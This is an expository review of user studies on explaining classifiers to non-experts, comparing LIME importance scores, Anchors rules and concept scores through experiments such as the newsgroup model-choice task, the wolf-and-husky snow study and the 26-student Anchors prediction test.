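# Rules, Concepts or Importance Scores: What User Studies Show About Explaining Models to Non-Experts

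## Three kinds of explanation and how they are tested on people

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Much of the field deals with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as spam or not spam, wolf or husky, and good loan or bad loan. A classifier takes each input as a set of features, such as the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a form. Its output for one input is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. A training algorithm, rather than a person, creates the decision procedure by fitting it to past examples, and the result is often a mass of numbers that even the developers cannot interpret.

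In this field, an explanation is a short account of one prediction, or of the model's general behaviour, that a person can understand. Three common forms are importance scores, if-then rules and human-level concepts. Researchers often hold that rules and concepts work better than importance scores for people without machine-learning training, and they have tested parts of this idea in experiments.

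### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a bank uses a classifier with two outputs, "grant" and "refuse". Maria applies for a $12,000 loan. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.71, compared with an average of 0.40 across all applicants, and the bank turns her down.

An importance vector gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. Here a plus sign marks a push towards refusal.

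| Feature | Maria's value | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | 3 | +0.24 |
| Debts as a share of income | 46% | +0.15 |
| Loan amount | $12,000 | +0.06 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.05 |
| Yearly income | $52,000 | −0.09 |

In this example, adding all five scores to the average of 0.40 gives Maria's 0.71. Not every method guarantees that the scores add up this way. For images, the same kind of explanation is a saliency map, a heat map with a score for every pixel.

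A rule-based explanation of the same refusal might read, "If an applicant has missed at least two payments in the past two years and owes more than 40% of her income, the model refuses." The rule's precision is 96%, meaning that the model refuses 96% of applicants who meet both conditions. Its coverage is 8%, the share of all applicants who meet both conditions. Let f be the model, x Maria, z an applicant drawn at random, and A(z) = 1 when z meets the conditions. Then precision is P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1) and coverage is P(A(z) = 1). Neither figure measures whether the refusal was right, so if the model is wrong about Maria, even a rule with perfect precision reproduces the mistake.

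In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an "anchor" as a rule whose precision meets a preset threshold (0.95 in their examples), so that when the rule applies, the model almost always makes the same prediction whatever the other features are. In one anchor they computed for a real lending dataset, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For middling credit scores, the rule also needed a range for the loan amount. A rule that lists every detail of Maria's file is perfectly precise but applies to nobody else, so the search favours rules with wide coverage.

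A concept-based explanation uses terms a loan officer might use, such as payment trouble (0.93), overstretched (0.88) and settled life (0.21), instead of the entries on the form. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed scores of this type in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it. The score is the share of inputs in a class for which a small shift towards the concept, inside the model, strengthens the prediction of that class. A score of 0.88 for "overstretched" therefore means that such a shift would strengthen the prediction of "refuse" for 88% of the applications in the refusal class. This score describes refusals as a group, so Maria can only infer from it how the concept affected her own application, although the same technique can also produce a figure for a single input.

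### What each form leaves out

The table of scores doesn't show where the scores stop applying. Missed payments added 0.24 for Maria, but they might add almost nothing for an applicant with four times her income. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) saw this as the main weakness of their own earlier method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input and shows its weights as importance scores. Even when the weights are accurate near that input, users can't easily tell how far from it they still apply. In a film review example from the *Anchors* paper, the word "not" gets a positive score in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader who applies that score to "not good" will get the model's prediction wrong.

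The scores also do not show what would happen if a feature changed, though people read them that way. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal machine-learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. All nine could rank the features by their scores, but four wrongly took the sign and size of a feature's score as a guide to what raising the feature's value would do. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 participants. Those who saw importance scores and a brief note, with no further help, correctly answered 67.6% of the four questions that the scores could settle. Their accuracy over all ten questions was 49.3%, which implies roughly 37% on the six where the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

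People had similar trouble with other kinds of explanation. Another group in the experiment saw curves of how the prediction changes as one feature varies, and they did no better overall (40.1%). In the interviews, seven of the nine people read too much into a counterfactual explanation, which states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. They assumed that the features in it must be the most important ones. Xuan and colleagues did not test if-then rules, so their results do not show whether a rule's stated conditions would have kept people from making the same mistake.

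A rule has explicit conditions, but it gives no information about cases that don't meet them. The rule for Maria does not apply to an applicant with one missed payment, but that doesn't mean the model would grant his loan. Rules also don't rank features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, points out that an anchor assigns no number to individual features. Maria therefore cannot learn whether her missed payments or her debts weighed more. Rules also become unwieldy for close calls. Ribeiro and colleagues show a man whose income the model places above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his age band, occupation, race and country, and it fits hardly anyone else. They concede that importance scores may be the better choice there, but warn that users may still generalise wrongly from them.

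Concept scores cover only the concepts an analyst has chosen to define. If no analyst collected files of people who had recently moved house, "recently moved" will never appear among the scores, however heavily the model relies on it. Kim and colleagues accept that no such method can cover every concept people have. The examples used to define a concept matter as much as its label. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a concept named "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed many suits and ties. A reader who sees "overstretched 0.88" has to trust that the analyst's examples of overstretched applicants resemble the people she would describe that way.

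### Why one form might suit non-experts better

The first argument for rules is that they take less effort to use. To apply Maria's importance scores to a new applicant, a person has to judge which scores carry over and then add them up, whereas applying the rule means checking two conditions. The *Anchors* paper argues that linear explanations demand mental calculation and that people may apply them where they do not hold, while a rule makes clear where it applies. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) offers some support for this account of how people reason. It describes a preliminary study in which 24 participants had to work out a model's decisions. When given weights, they either calculated approximately or went by what individual features contributed. When given rules in the form of a decision tree, they followed the thresholds from one attribute to the next. However, both explanations covered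 the whole model, so the study could not test whether people apply local scores where they do not hold.

The argument for explaining models with concepts is that people already understand a word like "striped", whereas a pixel value means nothing to them. One of Kim and colleagues' design goals was that users should need little or no machine-learning expertise, but a concept score is still a number that a reader can misread.

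Importance scores also have advantages for lay users. They rank the features, including those that counted in Maria's favour, and a person can apply them to any new case. They give some sort of answer for the applicant with one missed payment, whom the rule doesn't cover. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, suggested that laymen may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with the network diagrams a specialist could read. Two years later the same three researchers were arguing for rules. Experiments matter because there are plausible arguments for both.

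### Levels of evaluation and five tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and later researchers have largely kept their scheme. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on real tasks, such as loan officers working through actual applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing these explanations with ones that human colleagues write. Human-grounded evaluation gives a simplified task to lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for quality, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question.

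Only about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI involve human subjects, according to an estimate cited by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. Yet a method may score better on a computed measure without its explanations becoming more useful to people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants highlighted stretches of a time series that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the stretch that determined the simulated model's prediction. People predicted the model less well at 70% than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no additional difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

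When people do take part, what they have to do varies a great deal. Five tasks matter most for comparing scores, rules and concepts.

Predicting the model's output is the most direct test. In forward simulation, participants study some explanations, then see new applicants and state what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Baer and colleagues gave each participant 20 practice cases with feedback and then 20 test cases without it. Some experimenters also allow "I don't know" and score each participant on two measures. Human precision is the share of answered cases that the participant predicts correctly, and perceived coverage is the share of all cases that the participant feels able to answer. Someone who answers 8 cases out of 20 and gets 7 right has a human precision of 87.5% and a perceived coverage of 40%. Someone who answers all 20 and gets 15 right has 75%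 and 100%, and which of the two understands the model better depends on what they need that understanding for.

One test is whether people notice a bad feature, meaning one that the model relies on but whose link to the outcome does not hold outside the training data. For example, the bank might have numbered its old files so that defaulters ended up with high application numbers, and the model might have learned to rely on those numbers. The LIME paper mentions a real case in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome to predict.

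In a model-choice task, participants see explanations of two models and pick the one they expect to work better in use. The test is useful only when accuracy on past data is misleading, for example if the more accurate model did better by relying on application numbers.

People who can predict a model's output cannot always name the features it used. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the model accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had relied on.

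Deciding with the model's advice is closest to ordinary use. For example, a loan officer sees the application, the model's recommendation and an explanation, then makes the final decision. Success means deciding correctly, which depends on the officer's skill and the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the explanation, so an officer who ignores the explanation may still do well. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which success at predicting a model's output was a poor guide to success in a real task of this sort.

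Each of these tasks needs a baseline condition, a group or phase without the explanation under test. Most people would guess that a bank refuses applicants with three missed payments, and without a baseline, a study would credit the explanation for correct guesses that people could make without it.

### Two kinds of expertise

A "non-expert" may be an experienced loan officer who knows nothing about machine learning or a machine-learning student who knows nothing about lending. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing users on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the data's subject, and familiarity with the wider social setting. Within each they distinguish theory, practical skill with tools, and personal experience, so a patient who has lived with a disease for years counts as knowing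 something about it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, would add skill in data analysis as a separate category. That seems sensible, since someone used to reading charts may read signed scores easily without any training in machine learning.

The terms "non-expert" and "lay participant" are clearest when they refer only to people without machine-learning training and subject knowledge is reported separately. A dermatologist can then be both a non-expert and a domain expert.

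Knowledge of lending and knowledge of algorithms help with different tasks. A person needs to know something about loans, but nothing about algorithms, to see that an application number is a bad feature. In forward simulation, knowledge of lending can even make predictions worse, because an experienced loan officer may predict what a sensible bank would do instead of what the model does. Baer and colleagues chose artificial data partly to prevent this.

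Many researchers do not report enough to show whether participants lacked knowledge of AI, of the subject, or of both. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 34 reported what participants knew about AI and 57 what they knew about the subject. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) could identify only 9 of 116 participant groups with knowledge of both, largely because most studies never assessed knowledge of machine learning. In their credit experiment, Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate their own familiarity with both. Most reported less than moderate familiarity with AI systems (71%) and with applying for a higher credit limit (81%).

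## The 2016 LIME experiments: choosing a model, removing bad words, noticing snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested importance scores on people before they argued for rules. Their 2016 paper on LIME reports three experiments. In the first, crowdworkers with no machine-learning expertise picked the better of two text classifiers. In the second, crowdworkers who also lacked that expertise deleted words that a classifier should not have been using. In the third, graduate students who had studied machine learning examined a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants dealt with bad features in all three experiments and were never asked to predict the model's output.

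### How LIME computes its scores

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it on new inputs. It first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, in a photograph. LIME then makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed (in a photograph, the missing patches turn grey), and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model's weights serve as importance scores, and LIME caps how many parts may have a non-zero weight.

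Suppose a model gives a message a 0.80 probability of being about atheism. Without the word "Posting" the probability is 0.35, without "Host" it is 0.65, and without either it is 0.20. A constant of 0.20 plus weights of 0.45 for "Posting" and 0.15 for "Host" reproduces all four outputs. Real models rarely fit such a sum exactly. If the model had returned 0.30 for the copy without either word, no constant and pair of weights would fit all four outputs, and LIME would prioritise fitting the copies nearest to the original.

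In symbols, let f be the model, x the input and z an altered copy. Let z′ be the string of ones and zeros that records which parts z still has. From a family of simple models, LIME picks the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the copies. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g has more than K non-zero weights and to zero otherwise, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K parts exactly is impractical, so they first select K parts with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a large random forest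 took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

The researchers also checked whether the scores were accurate. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But LIME can only find what removing parts of the input reveals. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches won't show that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone isn't located in any one patch.

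### Choosing which cases to show

Each explanation covers a single prediction, and people won't read thousands of them before approving a model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a small set of explanations that together show as many of the model's important features as possible. The user sets a budget B, the number of cases they are willing to look at.

The procedure runs LIME on every document and records the absolute weight W_ij of each word j in the explanation of each document i. The importance of a word is I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij). A word with a weight of 0.5 in eight explanations has an importance of √4 = 2, while a word with the same weight in two explanations has an importance of 1. The value of a set of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts once, so a document adds nothing if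 the other documents' explanations already include every word in its own.

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds whichever document raises the total most until the budget runs out. Because the value function is submodular, meaning that a document adds less the more documents the set already contains, the resulting total is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

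This works for text because the same word can occur in many documents, but two photographs of dogs don't share any superpixels. Grassal (2018) discusses this difficulty at some length in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, a seminar report from Heidelberg University. Ribeiro and colleagues left the problem of picking images for later and chose the photographs for their wolf experiment themselves.

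### Picking the better of two classifiers

For the model-choice task, the researchers used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts commonly used to benchmark text classifiers. They trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly. Much of that accuracy came from bad features. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The classifier also relied on the names of people who posted often.

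The researchers then removed many such features from the data and trained a second classifier on this "cleaned" version. To test both classifiers on other text, they collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. On the new pages, the original classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%.

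The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues describe them as "by no means machine learning experts" but people with basic knowledge of religion. Each participant saw six documents, with explanations of both classifiers side by side. Each explanation contained at most six words. Participants then said which classifier would perform better in the real world. The researchers randomised the position of the classifiers and the order of the documents.

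The experiment had four settings, with 100 people in each. The settings combined two ways of choosing documents (submodular pick or a random draw) with two ways of choosing words (LIME or a simpler "greedy" method). The greedy method keeps removing the word that contributes most to the prediction until the prediction changes or it reaches the word limit.

The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart, but Grassal puts the best setting, LIME with submodular pick, at 90%. With 100 people, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues describe all four settings as good for identifying the better classifier. LIME did better than the greedy method with either way of choosing documents, and submodular pick did better than random selection. Most participants said they decided by noticing that one classifier used words with more relevant meanings.

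No group chose between the classifiers without explanations. This is a weakness, but it probably doesn't undermine the result. People guessing at random would have been right about half the time. People who saw only the documents and predictions might have done worse, since the original classifier makes fewer mistakes on newsgroup posts. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still did not notice its serious problems.

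A more serious limitation is that all 400 people judged the same pair of classifiers. The researchers had made the better one by removing features that had nothing to do with religion, so choosing the classifier with the sensible words was bound to be the right strategy. That strategy would fail if the better model relied on predictive but odd-looking features, or if both models used sensible words and one gave them the wrong weights. One pair of models can't show how often that happens. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) makes the related point that results from current test set-ups might not transfer to real-world use, and proposes a collection of decoy datasets and deliberately faulty models.

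The task also depended on what participants already knew. In an earlier simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial noise features to the data, and the simulated user distrusted any that appeared in an explanation. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves which words to distrust, which was easy with "Posting" and "Host" in a debate about God but would be harder on a less familiar subject.

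The experiment doesn't show whether importance scores are better or worse than rules, because no group saw rules. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that their framework could also produce decision trees as explanations, and said they would like to see a comparison with real users. They later ran such an experiment with rules.

### Deleting words from a classifier

In the second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the original classifier, which scored 57.3% on the web pages. Each worker saw ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. Ribeiro and colleagues separately published a demonstration version of the system, in which users clicked on a word to mark it and the word turned red with a line through it.

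Ten people took part in the first round. The researchers removed the words each person chose and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new people then cleaned each of those, which made 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. None of the participants saw or knew about the web pages used for scoring. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so all three rounds took just under 11 minutes of human work per classifier.

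The gains again appear only in a chart, from which Grassal reads an average improvement of 20% in test accuracy after three rounds. If that means percentage points, the classifiers reached roughly 77%, well above the 69.0% of the version the researchers had cleaned themselves; if it is a relative gain, they roughly matched that version. Either way, people without machine-learning training substantially improved a model in a few minutes. The classifiers improved more when submodular pick chose the documents than when they were random, and participants removed more words over the three rounds, an average of 200 compared with 157.

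The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. Agreement alone wouldn't establish that, because people can share a mistaken idea of which words matter, but the accuracy on the web pages is independent evidence that most of the deletions were good.

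It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Every participant saw LIME's words, and the experiment compared only two ways of choosing documents. A useful baseline would have given people a list of the most common words in the training data and asked them to cross out anything unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurs in more than a fifth of the training examples, so it would probably have been on that list. Unlike such a list, LIME directs attention to words that affect the predictions. This must save effort in a large vocabulary, but the experiment did not measure how much.

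The workers could also do well without understanding the classifier. They needed to recognise words unrelated to Christianity or atheism, and the size and sign of the scores hardly mattered for that. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that lay people can use a list of influential features to find bad ones when the features are ordinary words on a familiar subject. The misreadings Xuan and colleagues found among people using importance scores for credit decisions would have done little harm here.

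### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the third experiment, now a famous example in explainable AI, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They selected 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

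The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The researchers wanted people who knew that a model can learn a misleading pattern, so the participants are not non-experts as this report uses the term.

The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the superpixels behind each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers.

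| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small, but these changes are unlikely to be chance. Assuming no student changed in the opposite direction, 13 newly mentioned snow and 7 lost trust. If changes in either direction were equally likely, splits this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 times for snow and once in 64 for trust.

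The harder problem is that the same people answered twice. Looking again at ten photographs, two of which the classifier got wrong in a revealing way, gave them another chance to notice the snow. People who are asked "do you trust this?" again, right after seeing new material, may also take it as a hint that their answer should change. A separate group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the shift came from repetition. LIME probably accounts for most of it, since snow is hard to miss in a picture that shows little else. But before seeing any explanation, 12 students had suggested snow and 17 distrusted the classifier.

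In an article for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the researchers wrote that their experiments showed that both machine-learning experts and lay users "greatly benefit" from such explanations. That summary is fair only if the tasks are kept separate, because the lay users worked with words and the trained students with images. The experiments don't show whether a lay person would have drawn the right conclusion from the highlighted snow. A person can see that a model relies on snow without realising that it will therefore fail on a husky in snow.

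### What people rely on when they approve a model

Later experiments on images were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The researchers recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

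One of the models was sound, another was trained on randomly assigned labels, and a third had lost the training in its final layer. In a fourth condition, the sound model was given breeds it had not been trained on. These three faults all produced wrong breed names, and the testers firmly rejected the models. The median ratings for the model with random labels were 1, 2 and 1 under the three kinds of saliency map. However, the testers overwhelmingly cited the wrong labels as their reason, and rarely the maps.

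The remaining model had the same kind of fault as the wolf classifier. In its training photographs, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs kept those backgrounds, so the predicted breeds would mostly have been right and did little to reveal the fault. The testers were unsure about this model. Most noted that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some testers recommended the model for sale.

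Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from such maps and rely mainly on the predictions. For the model that relied on backgrounds, their own averages suggest something more mixed:

| Type of saliency map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

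With the first two types, testers rated the faulty model far lower than the sound one, but with the third they rated it slightly higher. "Importance scores" therefore covers methods that can have quite different effects on the same people. The study had no group without maps, so the artificial backgrounds themselves may have made some testers suspicious. The researchers add that people may have relied on the labels because they can recognise dog breeds. Someone who can't read X-rays couldn't rely on labels in this way when checking a model that reads them.

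The human study did not include LIME. A separate computational test used a classifier that had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and LIME and most of the 14 other methods pointed to the background. An explanation can therefore contain this information without leading people to reject the model.

A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included the missing baseline condition. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants were warned about possible bad features. For a model that relied on a bad feature, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4 out of 5, with or without the warning. Saliency maps lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. Only people who had both the warning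 and concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2.

Adebayo and colleagues cite the snow example as one of the demonstrations that made explanations look effective for finding bad features, and their computed tests suggest why it worked so well. When a model had learned to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, the maps showed this on X-rays that had the tag, but not clearly on X-rays without one. The maps therefore help only if someone already suspects the tag or happens upon it. In the wolf experiment, the researchers had already included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow among the ten photographs. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a user who trusted them could reject a sound model. When the bad feature was a slight blur in the background, the maps did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew what to look for.

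## The 2018 Anchors experiment: rules against importance scores with machine-learning students

The LIME experiments had no group that saw rules. In the *Anchors* paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs after seeing either importance scores from LIME or rules from their new method. The students were usually more accurate with rules, but they declined to answer far more often, so the result depends a good deal on how one scores "I don't know".

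### What makes a rule an anchor

Precision and coverage are proportions of a population of cases, so the method needs a way to generate cases. Ribeiro and colleagues draw altered versions of the input x from a perturbation distribution, D. For tabular data, they hold the rule's conditions fixed and take all the remaining entries from one other row of the data. For text, they replace the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For a photograph, they cover every superpixel outside the rule with a different picture.

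For a rule A, the precision prec(A) is then the share of altered cases meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as x, and the coverage cov(A) is the share of all altered cases that meet them. An anchor must hold for x itself and have a precision of at least τ, the threshold of 0.95. Computing the precision exactly would mean running the model on every possible altered case, so the researchers estimate it from samples and accept a small risk of error. Among the rules that pass, they want the one that applies most widely:

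maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the method may wrongly certify a rule about one time in twenty.

The 2016 workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, had a different objective. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough. They treated length as a stand-in for the reader's effort and expected longer rules to cover less. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out that the software's default version for text still minimises length, because coverage can take a lot of computation. In their example, a model rated a restaurant review positive, and the anchor is the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

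### Searching one condition at a time

A person described by 12 features has 4,096 possible rules, since each feature can be included in a rule or left out. A review with 30 different words has more than a billion. The search therefore starts with an empty rule and adds features to it.

For Maria, the loan applicant from the first section, the model might refuse 40% of the altered cases when the rule has no conditions. The search first tries each condition that is true of her on its own. "At least two missed payments" might raise the share of refusals to 80%, "debts above 40% of income" to 70%, and "income below $60,000" only to 45%. None of these reaches 95%, so the search adds a second condition to each of the best ones. The pair "at least two missed payments and debts above 40% of income" reaches 96% and covers 8% of applicants, which makes it an anchor. If another pair reached 95.5% and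 covered 11%, the search would return that one instead, because it chooses the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach 95%.

A simpler version of the search keeps a single candidate after each round, so it can't undo a bad first choice. The researchers therefore used beam search, which keeps several candidates (ten in their experiments). Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far. The search always finishes, because a rule listing everything about Maria, though useless, is perfectly precise.

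Most of the computation goes into estimating precision. To avoid wasting samples on rules unlikely to be chosen, Anchors treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. Each candidate rule has an estimated precision with an upper and a lower confidence bound. At each step, the algorithm draws one more sample for the current top candidate and one for the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops when the other candidate's upper bound is no more than a set tolerance (0.1) above the top candidate's lower bound. If it is still unclear whether the top candidate's precision passes 0.95, the algorithm keeps sampling until the confidence bounds settle it.

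In 2018, an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured averages of 0.2 to 8.5 seconds for three models that predict income, but 513 seconds for a language model that classifies film reviews. They cut the 513 seconds to 59 by storing half-finished rules and adapting them to new inputs.

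### Simulated users

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users on three tabular datasets with three kinds of model. A simulated user with an anchor predicted the model's output only when the anchor's conditions held, and these predictions were right 93% to 99.7% of the time on average. It is much less clear how to simulate a user with a list of importance scores, such as a LIME explanation. A naive user who applied one LIME explanation to every new case was right only 66% to 81% of the time.

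The researchers also simulated a more careful LIME user, who answered only when the scores gave a high enough probability. They tuned the cut-off on the test data to match the precision of anchors, which no real user could do. The best cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91%, depending on the dataset and model. With these cut-offs, LIME covered more cases than anchors in some comparisons and fewer in others. The scores therefore often contained enough information for cautious predictions, but users could not tell from them which cut-off to use. An experiment was needed to find out whether real people would behave more like the naive user or the careful one.

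### What the 26 students did

The students first worked with two tables. The Adult data are census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The recidivism data describe people released from prison, and the model predicts whether the police will arrest them again. One anchor for the second model was, in effect, "If a person has no prior convictions, no prison violations and a crime not against property, the model predicts no rearrest."

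For each table, a student browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. The student then saw one explanation and predicted ten more cases, and saw a second explanation and predicted another ten. Students who saw LIME explanations for the first table saw anchors for the other. Students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

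The other two tasks used a model that answers questions about a picture. Here a rule consists of words in the question. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the word "What" was enough to make a similar model answer "dog" to questions about a photograph of a dog, even "What floor is featured in this picture?" For each picture, the students predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after, choosing from five possible answers. Each student saw LIME explanations for one picture and anchors for the other. Both kinds of explanation used at most five words or features.

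| Task | Explanations seen | Human precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| | One, LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| | One, anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| | Two, LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| | Two, anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| | One, LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
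| | One, anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| | Two, LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| | Two, anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
| First picture | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| | One, LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| | One, anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| | One, LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| | One, anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

The best evidence for rules comes from the first picture. After one LIME explanation, students were more confident and answered nearly twice as many questions as before, but they got a slightly smaller share right. With an anchor, they answered somewhat fewer questions than before and were right 93% of the time.

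The results on the two tabular datasets are less one-sided. On the recidivism data, the two methods had nearly the same precision after one explanation. On Adult, LIME was more precise after two explanations (89.9% against 87.4%). When students saw a second explanation, LIME's precision rose by about 22 points on Adult but fell by 25 on recidivism. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME is unreliable, but some of it may be noise, because the groups were small. About 13 students used each method on each dataset, and each student saw ten cases per round, for a total of about 130 cases. The published coverage figures fit that number. The 97.8% precision for one anchor on the recidivism data is therefore based on only 32 answers.

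The students' high precision with anchors also follows partly from how anchors are selected. Anyone who correctly applies a rule that has passed a 95% precision threshold will be right about 95% of the time, whether or not they understand the model more broadly. The students showed that they could check a rule's conditions and decline to predict when those conditions weren't met. This is still informative, because the LIME group could also decline to predict and often didn't.

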